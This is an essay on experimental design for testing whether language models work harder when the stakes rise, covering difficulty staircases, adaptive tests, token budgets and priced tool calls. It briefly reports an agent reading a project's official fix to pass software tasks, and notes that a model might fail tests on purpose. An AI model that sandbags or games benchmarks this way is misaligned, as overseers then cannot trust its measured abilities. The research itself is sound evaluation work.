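An experimenter can separate these explanations by adding conditions. A neutral passage of the same length measures distraction, and a request for a shorter answer measures obedience. A message that lowers the stakes without commenting on effort, such as a statement that the answer is one of a thousand spare copies, comes closer to testing motivation.

A condition with no stated outcome is useful for the same reason. In the tenth of Zhou and Ackerman's pairs where a model's preference was strongest, the text for the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time, more than in any other tenth. The researchers traced this to the policy outcomes, which included measures that the models ranked very low, such as a nationwide ban on abortion. Texts for favoured policies were no better than texts written with no stated outcome, so the models had apparently written worse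 for policies they disliked. Without the no-outcome condition, the models would have seemed to be making extra effort for policies they favoured.

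## Setting task difficulty so that effort can matter

Zhou and Ackerman chose tasks for their panda experiment by trying several kinds until an exhortation improved the work. Difficulty titration is more systematic because it varies the size of a single kind of task. Weak and strong models can then each be tested on that task at a level where their effort matters.

### Choosing a task and fixing the levels

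Many tasks have a natural scale of difficulty. An arithmetic problem can have more digits, and a plan can need more steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A solution takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. Even writing tasks can be made harder by degrees, by adding constraints. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, added up to three constraints, such as a length limit, to ordinary writing requests and searched for combinations that a given model satisfied about half the time.

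The experimenter first tests the model at low stakes on problems of various sizes, with many attempts at each size. The experimenter then varies how much the model reasons and selects the sizes at which more reasoning produces more right answers. For the main experiment, the experimenter keeps those sizes fixed, generates new problems, and assigns the stakes at random. This is easier with language models than with people because a model normally begins each conversation with no memory of the last. It can therefore attempt the same problem at every level of stakes, so no condition gets easier problems by chance.

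Even at a well-chosen difficulty, the experiment needs many answers. If accuracy at low stakes is 60%, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% requires about 360 independent answers at each level of stakes. The same chance of detecting a rise to 80% requires about 80.

### Why a middling score is not enough

Wang and colleagues argue that the most informative questions about a model's ability are those it gets right about half the time. Questions that are too easy or too hard can hide large differences between models. They cite two models that scored 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA but differed by more than 20 points on a harder version.

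A question that measures ability well may still be useless for measuring a response to stakes. Suppose a model knows the capitals of 50 countries out of 100. It scores 50%, but it can't work out the other 50 by thinking for longer. Repeating each question would reveal this, because the model would get the same ones right every time. But if the model has narrowed a question down to two answers and guesses between them, its answers will vary, so repetition won't show that more thinking wouldn't help.

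A middling score can be misleading, as Oladri and colleagues' tests of a small DeepSeek model show. The model's 74% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, didn't improve with more than 256 tokens of reasoning, and neither did its score on competition problems. Its 59.5% average on olympiad-level problems combined runs that ended within the token limit, which were right 96.5% of the time, with runs that hit the limit, which were seldom right. Oladri and colleagues then tried 30 problems from a 2025 competition held after the model's training data ended. The model finished 11, all correctly, and got the other 19 wrong.

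The experimenter should measure accuracy at several token counts and choose tasks on which accuracy is still rising at the number of tokens the model uses at low stakes. Suppose a model uses 2,000 tokens at low stakes and scores 60% on each of two tasks. If 4,000 tokens would raise its score to 61% on one task and 72% on the other, only the second task is likely to show a response to stakes.

Effort settings are convenient for tracing this curve if they change the number of reasoning tokens. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), average reasoning tokens never fell as the setting rose, but the models' highest averages ranged from 1,076 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7,611 for GPT-5.2. For models whose settings have little effect, like the two that Hu and Wang tested on arithmetic, the experimenter can instead cut off reasoning at different lengths.

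The curve has to come from the same model and the same kind of task as the main experiment, because the effect of extra effort can vary with both. *TuringSpace* (2026), a set of 125 interactive visual puzzles, tested four models at every effort setting, and higher settings helped only some of them. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found no significant change from extra effort on two tests of reasoning about what other people think. *DyCon* (2026) reports that removing a model's reasoning hurt performance only a little on GSM8K but a lot on harder problems.

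To measure how reasoning affects a model's success, the experimenter has to vary how much that model reasons on the same problems. Comparisons between models can mislead. Across ten models on *TuringSpace*, those that reasoned for longer tended to do worse. The strongest, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 319 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 averaged 24,015 and solved 32% of the tasks. Comparing one model's long and short answers can also mislead. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 typically used four to six times as many reasoning tokens on failed attempts as on successful ones, probably because hard problems cause both long reasoning and failure.

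### Staircases

An efficient way to find the right size is to choose each problem's size based on the model's previous answers. Hearing researchers use this method, known as a staircase, to find the faintest sound a person can reliably detect. In *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, Levitt (1971) describes a version in which the task gets harder after two right answers in a row and easier after one wrong answer.

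Suppose a model adds up lists of numbers. The lists start at 20 numbers, and their length changes by two at a time. The model gets two lists right, so the next has 22 numbers. It gets two more right, and the length rises to 24. It then gets one right and one wrong, so the length drops back to 22, and another mistake lowers it to 20.

If p is the chance of a right answer at some size, the chance of two in a row is p². At a size where p is 90%, the next change makes the task harder 81% of the time. Where p is 50%, it does so only 25% of the time. The two directions balance when

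p² = 0.5, so p = 0.707

The staircase therefore settles around the size at which the model is right 70.7% of the time. Requiring three right answers in a row raises this to 79.4%, and requiring four raises it to 84.1%. The experimenter estimates the size by averaging the points at which the staircase changed direction. Levitt advises starting with steps that are too large rather than too small. A first step of twice the best step size reduces the method's efficiency by about 25%, while one of half the best step size eliminates nearly all of it.

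An experimenter can run one staircase at low stakes to choose a difficulty level for the main experiment, or run a separate staircase for each stakes condition. With separate staircases, accuracy settles at about 70.7% in every condition, and the experimenter compares the difficulty the model reached. A model that puts in more effort at high stakes should reach harder problems before its accuracy falls to 70.7%. This measure has no ceiling as long as the experimenter can make the problems harder.

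Each entry in the table is the difficulty at which the equation in the second section predicts 70.7% accuracy. Problems of difficulty 1 are the original questions from that section, and problems of difficulty 10 take ten times as many tokens for the same progress. The capability ceiling stays at 95%.

| System | Stakes of 0.1 | Stakes of 1 | Stakes of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser, no cap | 2.6 | 26 | 256 |
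| Maximiser, 64,000-token cap | 2.6 | 26 | 47 |
| Satisficer aiming at 90%, 64,000-token cap | 47 | 47 | 47 |

Without a token cap, a tenfold rise in stakes lets the maximiser reach problems that are ten times as slow to solve, even where the same rise hardly changed its accuracy on the original questions. The satisficer reaches the same difficulty at all stakes, because it keeps adding tokens to hold its accuracy at 90% until it hits the cap. A staircase can therefore replace a ceiling on scores with a ceiling on effort, so the experimenter should check how many runs hit the token cap.

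Levitt's one essential assumption is that accuracy moves in a single direction as difficulty changes. Some puzzles violate it, such as River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs in a four-person boat but had trouble with four or five pairs in a three-person boat. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless the boat's capacity stays the same.

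A sudden drop in accuracy causes a different problem. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), every model solved the first three levels of a puzzle about pouring water between jugs. Only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth, and none solved the fifth. On such a scale, a staircase would move back and forth between a level the model always solves and one it never solves. The experimenter would need finer steps or another task.

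Levitt also suggests mixing the trials of two staircases at random so that listeners can't predict the next sound. A model that sees each problem in a new conversation can't predict the next one anyway, but mixing the low-stakes and high-stakes trials is still worthwhile because a provider may change its model during the experiment.

### QUEST and adaptive tests for language models

A simple staircase uses only the last few answers to choose the next problem, while *QUEST* (Watson and Pelli, 1983) uses all of them. It assigns each difficulty a probability of being the model's threshold, updates these probabilities after every answer, and sets the next problem at the most probable threshold. *QUEST+* (2017) extends the method to tasks that vary in several ways at once. An experimenter could use it to vary problem size and token allowance together, to learn where the threshold lies and how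 quickly accuracy rises with extra reasoning.

Ordinary benchmarks have no difficulty setting, but some of their questions are harder than others. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) describes adaptive item selection, in which a program updates its estimate of a model's ability after each answer or batch of answers, then picks the question that should improve the estimate most. The program gets each question's difficulty from other models' results.

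Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) built such a test from the results of 102 models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, it gave less noisy scores than a random sample of questions and better predicted results on a related benchmark, with a fiftieth of the questions. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) used results from more than 3,000 models in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. Their program chooses at random among the five most informative questions, so that it doesn't keep returning to one type, and stops when its estimate is precise enough. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, it needed 41 questions to come close to the ability estimate from all 5,600. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes a similar method for scores that aren't simply right or wrong. With 2% of the usual evaluation budget, its ranking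 of models had a correlation of 0.75 with the full ranking, 0.13 higher than with random questions.

Savings like these would help with a stakes experiment, which has to repeat its questions in many conditions. But all these programs select questions that separate able models from less able ones, and extra reasoning may not help with those questions. An experimenter could use an adaptive test to find a model's rough level, then keep only the questions on which a larger token allowance improves its answers. If the main experiment also selected questions adaptively, a model that did better at high stakes would get harder questions in that condition, and its raw scores would no longer be comparable across conditions.

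### Three levels of difficulty and three of stakes

Once the difficulty levels are set, an experiment can test each one at several levels of stakes. Suppose a model scores about 97% on easy problems at low stakes, 60% on medium ones and 5% on hard ones, and more reasoning would improve its score only on the medium problems. For each right answer, the experimenter gives a charity one cent, $10 or $1,000, which makes nine conditions. Three levels of stakes are better than two because a response may begin only above a certain sum, as it apparently did in Nairobi, or level off before the highest sum.

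The table shows what should happen as the stakes rise.

| Explanation | Easy problems | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not value the outcome, or disbelieves the stakes | No change | No change | No change |
| It stops at a fixed standard | No change | No change | No change |
| It treats every task as important | No change; many tokens throughout | No change; many tokens throughout | No change; many tokens throughout |
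| It responds to stakes and has room to work harder | Tokens may rise, score flat | Tokens and score rise | Tokens may rise, score flat |
| It responds to stakes but is at an effort cap | Tokens may rise if they start below the cap | No change; tokens at the cap | No change; tokens at the cap |
| It saves effort until the stakes justify the task | No change | A jump, as it abandons fewer problems | No change if it sees that effort is useless |
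| It takes difficulty as a sign of importance | Tokens may rise, score flat | Little change; effort already high | Little change; effort already high |

The sixth row is what motivational intensity theory predicts, as described in the section on human effort. The fourth row could describe either a maximiser or a satisficer whose standard rises with the stakes. Flat scores and token counts in all nine conditions would rule out a score ceiling as the explanation, because the medium problems left room to improve. The model could still be indifferent to the stakes, disbelieve them, or be working to a fixed standard.

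The easy and hard problems are useful even though their scores can't rise much. If accuracy on the easy problems falls when $1,000 is at stake, the longer or stranger prompt may be distracting the model, and the same distraction could be hiding a gain on the medium problems. If accuracy rises on problems where extra reasoning didn't help in the pilot, the high-stakes prompt may contain clues to the answers.

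### Lucky selection, misleading cues and memorised answers

A short pilot can pick the wrong problems by chance. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems. An experimenter tries each one four times and keeps those that the model solved exactly twice. About 49 problems will qualify. The model solved 50% of its attempts at these problems in the pilot, but it will solve about 90% of them next time. If the experimenter uses the pilot as the low-stakes result and reruns the same problems at high stakes, the score will rise by about 40 points even if the stakes have no effect.

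Wang and colleagues guarded against this by trying each item 40 times. If a model has a 90% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds 24 times or fewer out of 40 is less than one in a million. Measuring performance at low and high stakes together on fresh problems removes the false gain however short the pilot was, although a bad pilot can still leave the experimenter with problems that are too easy.

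Difficulty can also change how important a task looks. A long, intricate problem may resemble the serious work in a model's training data more than a quick sum does, so the model may work hard on it regardless of the stated stakes. Token use rises with difficulty on *GIM*, which fits this idea, but hard problems need more tokens anyway. Conversely, a $1,000 prize for a simple sum may suggest a trick. An experimenter can reduce both problems by telling the model in every condition that a computer chose the difficulty and the prize independently. Asking the model in separate conversations how hard and how important each task seems would show whether this worked.

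A model that has seen a problem in training may recall the answer with hardly any reasoning. If it has memorised half the problems and can't solve the rest, it will score 50% regardless of effort. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, point out that people did better on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition than on the 2024 one, while models did worse, possibly because the older problems were in their training data. Newly generated puzzles are safer, but a model may have learned a solution that works for a famous puzzle at any size. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes the simple precaution of numbering the disks in the Tower of Hanoi at random instead of in order of size.

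### Giving up on very hard puzzles

Making a task harder can, past some point, make a model do less work. Estermann and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity*, gave four reasoning models a logic puzzle called Tents, in which the player places tents next to trees on a grid. On the puzzles they solved, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 used more tokens roughly in proportion to the grid's size. No model solved a grid with more than 100 squares, and beyond about that size o3-mini's reasoning got shorter. The other three models didn't show this decline.

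Shojaee and colleagues found a similar pattern in more models and puzzles. The puzzles were Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, swapping red and blue checkers, and rearranging stacks of blocks. They ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size, allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator. On small puzzles, versions of these models that didn't reason at length did as well as the reasoning versions or better. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, and neither version could solve the largest. The reasoning models used more tokens as the puzzles grew, but they began to use fewer near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though most were far below their token limit. The drop in token use was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

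Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that much of the collapse came from the experiment's design. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted these cases as failures. On the Tower of Hanoi, some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate, and writing a well-known program is a different task from carrying out thousands of moves.

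In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible River Crossing cases and the largest Tower of Hanoi cases. They replied that models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and that errors on the Tower of Hanoi came early. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. Giving the models the algorithm didn't help.

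Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether models fail at the Tower of Hanoi because the answer is too long by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight disks, and it used fewer tokens per request when the puzzle was too hard. But when two copies of the model worked on the puzzle in a dialogue, they kept using many tokens even when they failed, often moving the same disks back and forth. Whether a model appears to give up can therefore depend on how the experimenter sets up the task.

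A model can fail a long puzzle without giving up. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete 255 moves without a mistake only about 8% of the time. *A model of errors in transformers* found that accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi fell with the number of moves roughly as an accumulation of small random errors would predict. Checking might catch such errors, so effort may improve results on these puzzles more than the word "collapse" suggests.

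Newer models differ in how they handle problems that are too hard for them. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, gave several models 113 mathematics problems, most of them unsolved. The table shows the average number of tokens each model used in failed attempts at the easiest problems, which people have already solved, and at problems whose solution would be a major breakthrough.

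| Model | Already solved by people | Potential breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101,700 | 73,900 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79,100 | 54,800 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31,300 | 19,900 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60,900 | 64,100 |

Three of these models did less work on the hardest problems but still did a substantial amount. Where the researchers could read the reasoning, they also saw models change strategy more often on harder problems, and they suggest that models abandon each approach sooner. In *TopoBench* (2026), a set of spatial puzzles, DeepSeek V3.2 openly gave up in 464 of 900 attempts. Those attempts averaged 42,425 tokens, about twice as many as the successful ones, and none used fewer than 22,000. *OckBench* (2025) reports that OpenAI models generally used more tokens on harder problems, and that their token use was often high and always variable on problems they rarely solved.

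None of these experiments varied the stakes, so they can't show whether a larger reward would keep a model working for longer. An experimenter could test this with solvable puzzles just beyond the size at which a model starts to reason less. If the model used more reasoning tokens when the stakes were higher, that would be evidence that it responds to stakes, even if it still solved none of the puzzles. The prompt would need to state that a solution exists and ask for a short answer, so that the model has no reason to stop because the puzzle seems impossible or the list of moves too long.

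## Making extra effort costly with token budgets and tool calls

Even at the right difficulty, where extra effort can improve the result, a system may have no reason to save effort when the stakes are low. If using more tokens and tool calls has no downside, a maximiser uses every one that might help, as System B did in the first section, and looks the same as a system that ignores the stakes. Experimenters can tell the two apart by making tokens and tool calls scarce, so that the system has to give something up to work harder.

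### Prices, caps and shared budgets

Suppose a system can make up to ten tool calls on a problem. Each call submits one attempt with a 30% chance of being right, and one right attempt is enough to earn the reward. The results arrive only at the end. A maximiser makes all ten calls whether the reward is $1 or $10.

Charging for each call, as Gächter and colleagues did for mouse clicks, can break the tie. If each call costs 10 cents and the prize is $1, the fourth call adds 10.3 cents to the expected reward and the fifth adds only 7.2 cents, so the maximiser stops after four. If the prize is $10, even the tenth call adds 12 cents, so the maximiser makes all ten.

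A hard cap on calls doesn't have this effect by itself, because it only adds an effort ceiling. If the experimenter allows three calls, the maximiser makes all three at both levels of stakes, since it has nothing else to use them on.

A cap becomes informative when several tasks share it. Suppose the system has ten calls to divide between two equally hard problems, one worth $1 and the other $10. Each call it uses on one problem is unavailable for the other. The table shows what different systems would do.

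| System | Calls on the $1 problem | Calls on the $10 problem | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 2 | 8 | $9.93 |
| Satisficer aiming at 80% on each problem | 5 | 5 | $9.15 |
| Satisficer aiming at 50% for $1 and 90% for $10 | 2 | 7 | $9.69 |
| Stakes-blind system that splits evenly | 5 | 5 | $9.15 |
| Stakes-blind system that makes seven calls on the first problem | 7 or 3 | 3 or 7 | $7.49 or $9.83 |

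The maximiser stops at eight calls on the $10 problem because a ninth would add 17 cents, less than the 21 cents from a second call on the $1 problem. It makes ten calls in total, as the stakes-blind systems do, but its eight-to-two split shows that it prioritises the $10 problem.

The satisficer with a fixed standard is indistinguishable from the system that splits evenly. A budget of 20 calls would distinguish the two, since the satisficer would leave ten unused. The last system looks much like a maximiser whenever the $10 problem comes first, so the experimenter has to randomise the order.

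A shared budget measures only relative priorities. If both rewards become a hundred times larger, the maximiser still splits its calls eight to two. To test whether a system works harder when both rewards rise, the experimenter needs to attach a penalty to each call, and the system has to weigh that penalty against the rewards.

### Measurements that models didn't take

Section two left open whether language models act as if effort carries a penalty when nobody imposes one. The toy-block experiment by Everitt and colleagues suggests that some do. Each block was 5 to 10 centimetres tall. Each measurement returned the true height plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height, and the researchers told the models that repeated measurements would give a better estimate. For an 8-centimetre block, a single measurement is typically off by about 0.8 centimetres, and the average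 of 16 measurements by about 0.2.

In the simplest task, the model had three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. In the second, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible, which required thinking but no measuring. In the third, the model also had to build those towers, while the program replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted with text from Wikipedia. The fourth task combined all these difficulties, including unknown heights.

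To separate effort from skill, Everitt and colleagues also tested each component alone, for instance by asking the model only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the towers the model would build if it made errors of the same size in the full task. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the result the simulation predicts if the model uses its full ability. Suppose a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres, the simulation predicts 17 based on the model's measuring skill, and the model's towers average 16.5. Its goal-directedness is 1.5/2, or 75%.

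Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially on tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when building a tower than when only estimating a block's height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower anyway. The researchers found that longer conversations didn't explain the drop in measurements.

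Everitt and colleagues also found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, while telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, particularly with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the towers stayed well below what the model's measuring skill allowed.

This is good evidence of unused effort, and so of headroom. It reveals little about stake sensitivity, because nothing depended on the height of the tower. The discouraging prompt did describe the answer as unimportant, but it also included a question about why the model should bother, which directly invites less work.

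The researchers ran the models in March and April 2025, so they are old by now. The strongest was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. A later paper, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, points out that purely behavioural measures have a weakness, because a system might fail a test on purpose if failing serves another goal. Newer studies of shared budgets also compare what a model can do on a task alone with what it does when that task is part of something larger.

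### Tokens and effort settings as measures of effort

An experimenter who penalizes extra effort also has to count it. Tool calls are easy to count, but a reasoning model does much of its work by generating tokens, and researchers disagree about what token counts measure.

Hu and Wang compared the length of two GPT-OSS models' reasoning with the time people took on the same problems. There were six kinds of problem, from arithmetic to judgments about causes. Within each kind, problems that took people longer also tended to take the models more tokens, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.91. Across the six kinds, the correlation was about 0.89. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) made the same kind of comparison and adjusted for question length, since long questions take people longer to read. The relationship remained clear for the larger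 GPT-OSS model.

Hu and Wang found that the effort setting acted more as an upper limit than as a way to adjust token use. Even on problems that need longer reasoning, it changed the number of tokens only modestly.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, doubt that the tokens reflect effort at all. When they changed the length of the larger model's reasoning on six tasks, or removed the reasoning entirely, accuracy hardly changed on five of them. The model also used about as many tokens to add one-digit numbers as two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suggest that training data pair harder problems with longer solutions, and that models reproduce the length whether or not the problem requires it.

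Hu and Wang reply that token use varied with even small differences in difficulty, such as whether a sum required carrying a digit. They think this pattern is too detailed to come from a general habit of writing at length. But a model could also learn a detailed habit, so their reply doesn't settle the matter. The flat accuracy that Vankov and colleagues found doesn't settle it either, because a score ceiling could produce the same result on easy tasks.

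In a stakes experiment, a model might write more when $1,000 is at stake only because serious-sounding prompts tend to get long answers in its training data. Extra tokens are better evidence of effort if the model also gets more answers right on problems where a pilot has shown that reasoning helps.

Effort settings seem to work differently in agents. Sun and colleagues found that the setting acted like a multiplier on computation. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. If the setting were only an upper limit, a model that could finish within the lower limit would not have needed more. These results probably differ from Hu and Wang's because the models and tasks were different. A model adding two numbers soon has nothing left to do, whereas an agent repairing software can always run another test. On command-line tasks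 that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest settings, it averaged 6.6 checking steps at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest.

Sun and colleagues' results also show that counting only reasoning tokens can miss effort. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 model calls on tasks that it completed in 5.4 calls at the low reasoning setting, but the reasoning token count for the longer runs would be zero.

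Higher effort settings also changed how agents worked. In one software benchmark, the project's history contained the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. When the researchers removed the history and restricted web access, the model's success rate at extra-high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. If higher stakes also made an agent more likely to look up answers, its score could rise without better problem-solving.

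### Search agents under a limit or a price

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested a stated limit and a stated price on agents that answered factual questions with a search tool. In some runs, the tool had failed and returned only irrelevant paragraphs. The agents recognised 97–100% of these results as useless, but most kept searching until they had used all eight of their actions.

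After five useless results, models with seven or eight billion parameters were right 15–17% of the time if they answered at once, and at most 7% if they continued. The extra work lowered their scores, which is the opposite problem from the block experiment, where measurements went unused.

When the researchers stated the limit and displayed a counter, these small models gave most of their answers on the last permitted action. Doubling the limit moved those answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and roughly doubled the number of searches on a failed source, but did not improve accuracy. The number of calls depended on the limit rather than on whether another search would help. In a stakes experiment, this habit would create an effort ceiling.

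The researchers then deducted 0.05 for each call and gave 1 for a correct answer, so three further useless searches would lose 0.15. The small models still waited for the deadline. Qwen3-32B stopped partly in response to the evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered nearly every question, whatever its searches had returned. The deduction thus changed Haiku's behaviour but didn't make it weigh each search against its likely benefit. The reward for a correct answer never varied, so the experiment doesn't show how any of these models would respond to stakes.

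A model may also fail to respond because it doesn't work out what a price implies. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) describes a design that could detect this. A model has $10,000 to spend on 500 questions, and each web search costs between $0 and $10,000. At $20, the model can afford one search per question, and at $1,000 only ten in all. One version of the prompt gives the price and the total budget, and another adds the number of searches left. A model that saves searches only in the second version probably had trouble with the calculation. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) also sets prices for an agent's actions, and it varies the agent's budget across the point where a different tool becomes the better choice. Either design would become a stakes experiment if some questions were worth more than others.

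### When models budget well in one task and badly in another

A model that ignores a price in one kind of decision may respond to it in another. Wang and Xu's *ALLOCBENCH* (2026) gave models the same budgeting problem in several forms. A session has 60 items of eight types, and three of the types make up 85% of the items. The model sees one item at a time and can claim up to three types, earning a point whenever a claimed type appears. It therefore helps to pass over a type at first and see whether it comes up again.

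The items are coloured balls in the simplest form and mathematics problems in the others, where the model claims a type with a simple command, with a program whose correctness doesn't affect the reward, or with a working tool that it can reuse. The table shows how many of its claims each model made when a type first appeared.

| Model | Coloured balls | Problems, simple command | Problems, program required | Problems, working tool |
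|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

All four models usually waited when choosing balls but hardly ever when building tools. Claiming early isn't a serious mistake given what the models knew. Wang and Xu calculate that a player who has no idea how common each type is can expect 37.0 points from waiting for a second appearance and 36.7 from claiming at once. Waiting has a large advantage, 43.0 points against 34.6, only on sequences like those in the benchmark. It is more telling that the models changed policy even though the sequence of types was the same.

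Wang and Xu then charged Claude Haiku 4.5 up to 24 points for each claim. A common type appears about 17 times in a session, so at the highest charge almost no claim is worth making. With balls, the share of first appearances that Haiku claimed fell from 14–35%, depending on how many claims it could make, to 1–6%. When Haiku had to write a program, the share stayed between 85% and 100%. An experimenter using only the programming version could have concluded that Haiku was indifferent to the charge.

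The response in the ball game was also weaker than those percentages suggest. Haiku had become slower to buy claims, but it still lost an average of 61.8 points per session, when it could have lost nothing by claiming nothing. Five claims were available at 24 points each, so a loss of that size requires more than 2.5 claims per session.

### One token budget for a whole exam

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published experiment to the example with two rewards. The researchers gave seven open models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with one token budget for the whole exam. The models could see how many points each question was worth and were told in the prompt to maximise their total score. In one set of exams, the researchers assigned each question between 1 and 15 points at random, so its value was unrelated to its difficulty or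 position.

They estimated the effort on each question from the stretch of reasoning that followed its label, such as "Q3". The table shows how strongly this effort was related to three features of the question, averaged over 50 exams of each length. The figures for difficulty and position come from exams where every question was worth the same.

| Correlation of tokens with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
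|---|---|---|---|
| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and ran short of tokens for the later ones. On 20-question exams, DeepSeek V4 Flash did substantial work on fewer than five questions. Telling models to plan their use of the budget spread the work more evenly but didn't direct it to the valuable questions.

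The correlation of 0.11 with point value on the longest exams is small but probably not due to chance. If point values had no effect, the average correlation over 50 exams of this length would rarely be more than about 0.07 from zero. Some models may therefore have put slightly more work into questions worth more points.

A limit on total effort can't explain why the response was so weak, since the models could have moved tokens from one question to another. But a model could be trying to earn the points and still divide its tokens badly. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill with sets of six problems worth one point each. The researchers first gave each model the same problems separately, at several budgets, to learn what it could solve and how much budget that took. From these results they calculated the best possible division of the shared budget. This division beat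 the models' own in 71 of 72 comparisons, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. With a fairly generous token budget and no tools, three of six models would have done better by splitting the budget equally among the problems.

In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) asked 20 models to plan their token use before starting work. They scored the plans on a scale where 0 matches attempting the problems in random order and 1 matches a perfect plan. The average was 0.10 when models could use as many tokens as they needed on each problem from a shared budget, and −0.60 when they were held to their planned amounts. Models that can't predict their own token use may look indifferent to stakes under a shared budget. Being good at other tasks doesn't guarantee this ability. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.35 between agents' strength and how well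 they tracked their budgets.

Dividing ten tool calls between two equally hard problems takes much less planning than dividing thousands of tokens among 20 questions. A visible count of the remaining calls may also help. In *R³-Bench*, models came closer to the best division in 27 of 36 comparisons when they worked as agents with such a count than when they had only a token limit, although the agents also had tools. The experimenter can check that a model can divide its calls by telling it to put most of them into one problem. If it can do that but splits them evenly between the $1 and $10 problems, poor planning is a less likely explanation for the even split.

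Al Nazi and Roy Dipta made every problem worth one point because a model could otherwise treat high values as a sign of difficulty. An experimenter who varies the stakes can't keep the values equal, but can tell the model that they are random and can swap the two rewards on the same pair of problems. The swap shows whether the extra calls depend on the reward or the problem.

The model itself has to divide the token budget. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) uses a separate program to distribute tokens among questions, and the program gives none to questions that don't seem worth the tokens. In *PORA*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller that selects short or long reasoning before each of an agent's actions. Both methods can save computation, but a test that used either one would measure how the added system allocates effort instead of how the model does.

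### Stated prices and trained penalties

A person who pays for every mouse click goes home with less money, whereas a model that has 0.05 points deducted for a search loses only points in a prompt. The model may take the mention of a deduction as a request to be brief, which would be consistent with Claude Haiku's tendency to answer regardless of the evidence.

An experimenter can test whether a model treats the price as a cost by raising the price and the prize together. As in the mouse-click task, only their ratio matters to a maximiser. In the example at the start of this section, a maximiser makes four calls whether a call costs 10 cents and the prize is $1, or a call costs $1 and the prize is $10. A model that makes fewer calls in the second case is reacting to the price alone. If it makes the same number in both cases but more when only the prize rises, it is behaving as though the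 price were a cost.

A shared budget avoids part of this problem. If the program allows ten calls across two problems, the model can't make an eleventh, whatever it thinks of the stated penalty for calls. It doesn't need to mind using calls, but it still has to believe that the rewards matter and prefer a right answer on one problem to a right answer on the other.

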